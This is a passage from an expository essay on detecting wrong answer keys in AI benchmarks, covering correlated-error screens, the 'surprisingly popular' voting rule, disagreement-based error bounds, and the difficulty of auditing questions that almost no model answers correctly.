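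These studies measure shared mistakes against a key, so when the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly seems to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges err independently on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and 4% of the key's answers are wrong. Each judge then seems to be wrong on 8.6% of the questions, and the correlation between any two judges' apparent errors is 0.40, although their real errors are independent.

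Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation among the ten judges in their main panel rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges already disagreed with more than a third of the labels, so a few more wrong ones made little difference. The three leading models matched 91% to 93% of the labels, so a few per cent of wrong labels could explain a good part of their 0.56 correlation. The researchers' advice to measure shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples is sound, but checkers don't have such a set for very hard questions.

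Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. In the same study, the errors of leading and small models were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, a panel of just the three leading models was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel (93.3%, compared with 91.5%), because the small models made many more mistakes.

### An answer more popular than people expect

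Sometimes most people are wrong and a minority is right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a rule for this situation. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's largest and best-known city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a large majority for yes. The actual majority is smaller than predicted, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

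The same rule could be used on a disputed key. Suppose reviewers know from experience that 90% of them accept a right key and 60% accept a wrong one that repeats a common mistake. Before judging the key, they consider these two cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who accepts the key thinks it has a 60% chance of being right, and predicts that 78% of reviewers will accept it (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). A reviewer who rejects the key thinks it has a 20% chance of being right, and predicts that 66% will accept it.

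| | If the key is wrong | If the key is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who accept it | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | wrong | right |

A majority vote would accept the key in both cases. Asking reviewers how confident they are wouldn't reliably fix this. Prelec and colleagues prove that different answers can be correct even when the votes and stated confidence are identical.

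Their guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must start from the same background knowledge, know how votes would split in each possible case, and reason perfectly from their own piece of evidence. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of respondents, at least some of whom vote for the wrong answer. With more than two options, the people who choose an answer must also think it more likely to be correct than everyone else does. Even then, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that evidence may be misleading.

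The rule can still work when some of these ideal conditions aren't met, such as when people predict the votes only for the case they think more likely. Respondents who can't make a prediction and say "50:50" just move the result closer to the majority's. Fringe beliefs are a bigger problem. If 10% of people hold a false belief that everyone expects only 3% to hold, the false answer is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it.

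The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions. The reduction was largest for state capitals (48%) and smaller for general knowledge (14%). In one study, which resembles a review of expert answers, 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were malignant. Biopsies had already shown which lesions were malignant, and the rule agreed with those results more closely than a majority vote did.

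The main obstacle for answer keys is having too few reviewers. In the example above, the rule rejects a key when fewer than 75% of reviewers accept it. With 30 reviewers, it would reject 96% of wrong keys and accept 99% of right ones. With three, a single rejection lowers acceptance to 67%, so one dissenter is enough to reject a key. The rule would then reject 78% of wrong keys and accept 73% of right ones.

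Predictions can still be useful in a small panel as a reason to ask more questions. A reviewer who says "this is right, but most of my colleagues will reject it" probably knows something specific, such as a decades-old paper, and can tell the others what it is.

For panels of AI models, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) develops a related rule that also uses how the models' answers relate to one another. The rule did better than majority voting on MMLU and other datasets. Because it only combines the models' answers, it can't recover a fact that none of them has learned.

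### What disagreement proves

The methods described so far depend on assumptions about how people or models make mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines what can be concluded without such assumptions. If two experts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both could be right or both could be wrong.

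In any audit, the error rates of the reviewer and the key must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 18% of the questions, at least one of them is wrong on at least 9%, but the disagreement rate alone doesn't show which.

The limits can be tighter when an answer must fall into one of a few categories. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and chose A, B or a tie. One grader was a panel of people, who chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. The other was the model GPT-4, which chose A five times, B 18 times and a tie twice. Nobody needs the right answers to show that the two can't both be more than two-thirds right in every category:

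- Each chose A only five times, so the true number of As could be at most 7 (5/7 is 71%, but 5/8 is 63%).
- The panel chose B ten times, so there could be at most 14 Bs.
- GPT-4 chose a tie twice, so there could be at most 2 ties.

That makes 23 at most, but there are 25 pairs. So at least one grader must be right on at most two-thirds of some category.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports a much lower limit, 46%, but the grades listed in the paper don't support it, because one possible key makes both graders at least 56% right in every category. The text also gives slightly different counts for GPT-4, but they lead to two-thirds too. The method is still sound, and Corrada-Emmanuel recommends that anyone who builds a key from the votes of disagreeing experts publish a limit of this kind. Such a limit would be a useful addition to an agreement rate, although it can't detect a mistake on which everyone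 agrees.

### Questions that hardly any model gets right

Correlation signals work only when some models match the key and others miss it. If no model matches, a right key to a very hard question looks the same as a wrong key. If 80 models each have a 2% chance of matching, there is a 20% chance that none will. When just one or two match, the correlation depends on which ones were lucky, and a lucky guess by a weak model can make a right key look wrong. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure becomes unstable in such cases.

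Humanity's Last Exam had this problem by design, because its model filter admitted questions that the models of the time missed. When the exam came out, models matched too little of the key for a correlation screen to have been much use. A screen should work better now that the best models match more than half of the key, and benchmark makers could reasonably rerun it each time a stronger generation of models appears. Truong and colleagues advise adding new models every quarter.

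They also recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. Their own data for ThaiExam and AIR-Bench covered only about 40 models each. This target will be harder to reach for expensive benchmarks, or for private ones such as FrontierMath. Including many weak models raises the count, but they all score zero on the hardest questions, so their results add no information there.

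When even the best models miss a question, a checker can look at whether they gave the same answer. Guesses at a numerical answer should differ, so a shared answer suggests that either the key is wrong or the models made the same mistake. A specialist has to work through the problem to tell which.

Shared sources can also hide a wrong key. If strong models have memorised the key, or learned the same error from the web, they match it more often than weak models do, and the question appears sound. The ampule question in Humanity's Last Exam may be such a case. Models that are better at searching are more likely to find the misleading slide from California, so a correlation screen could easily pass the key.
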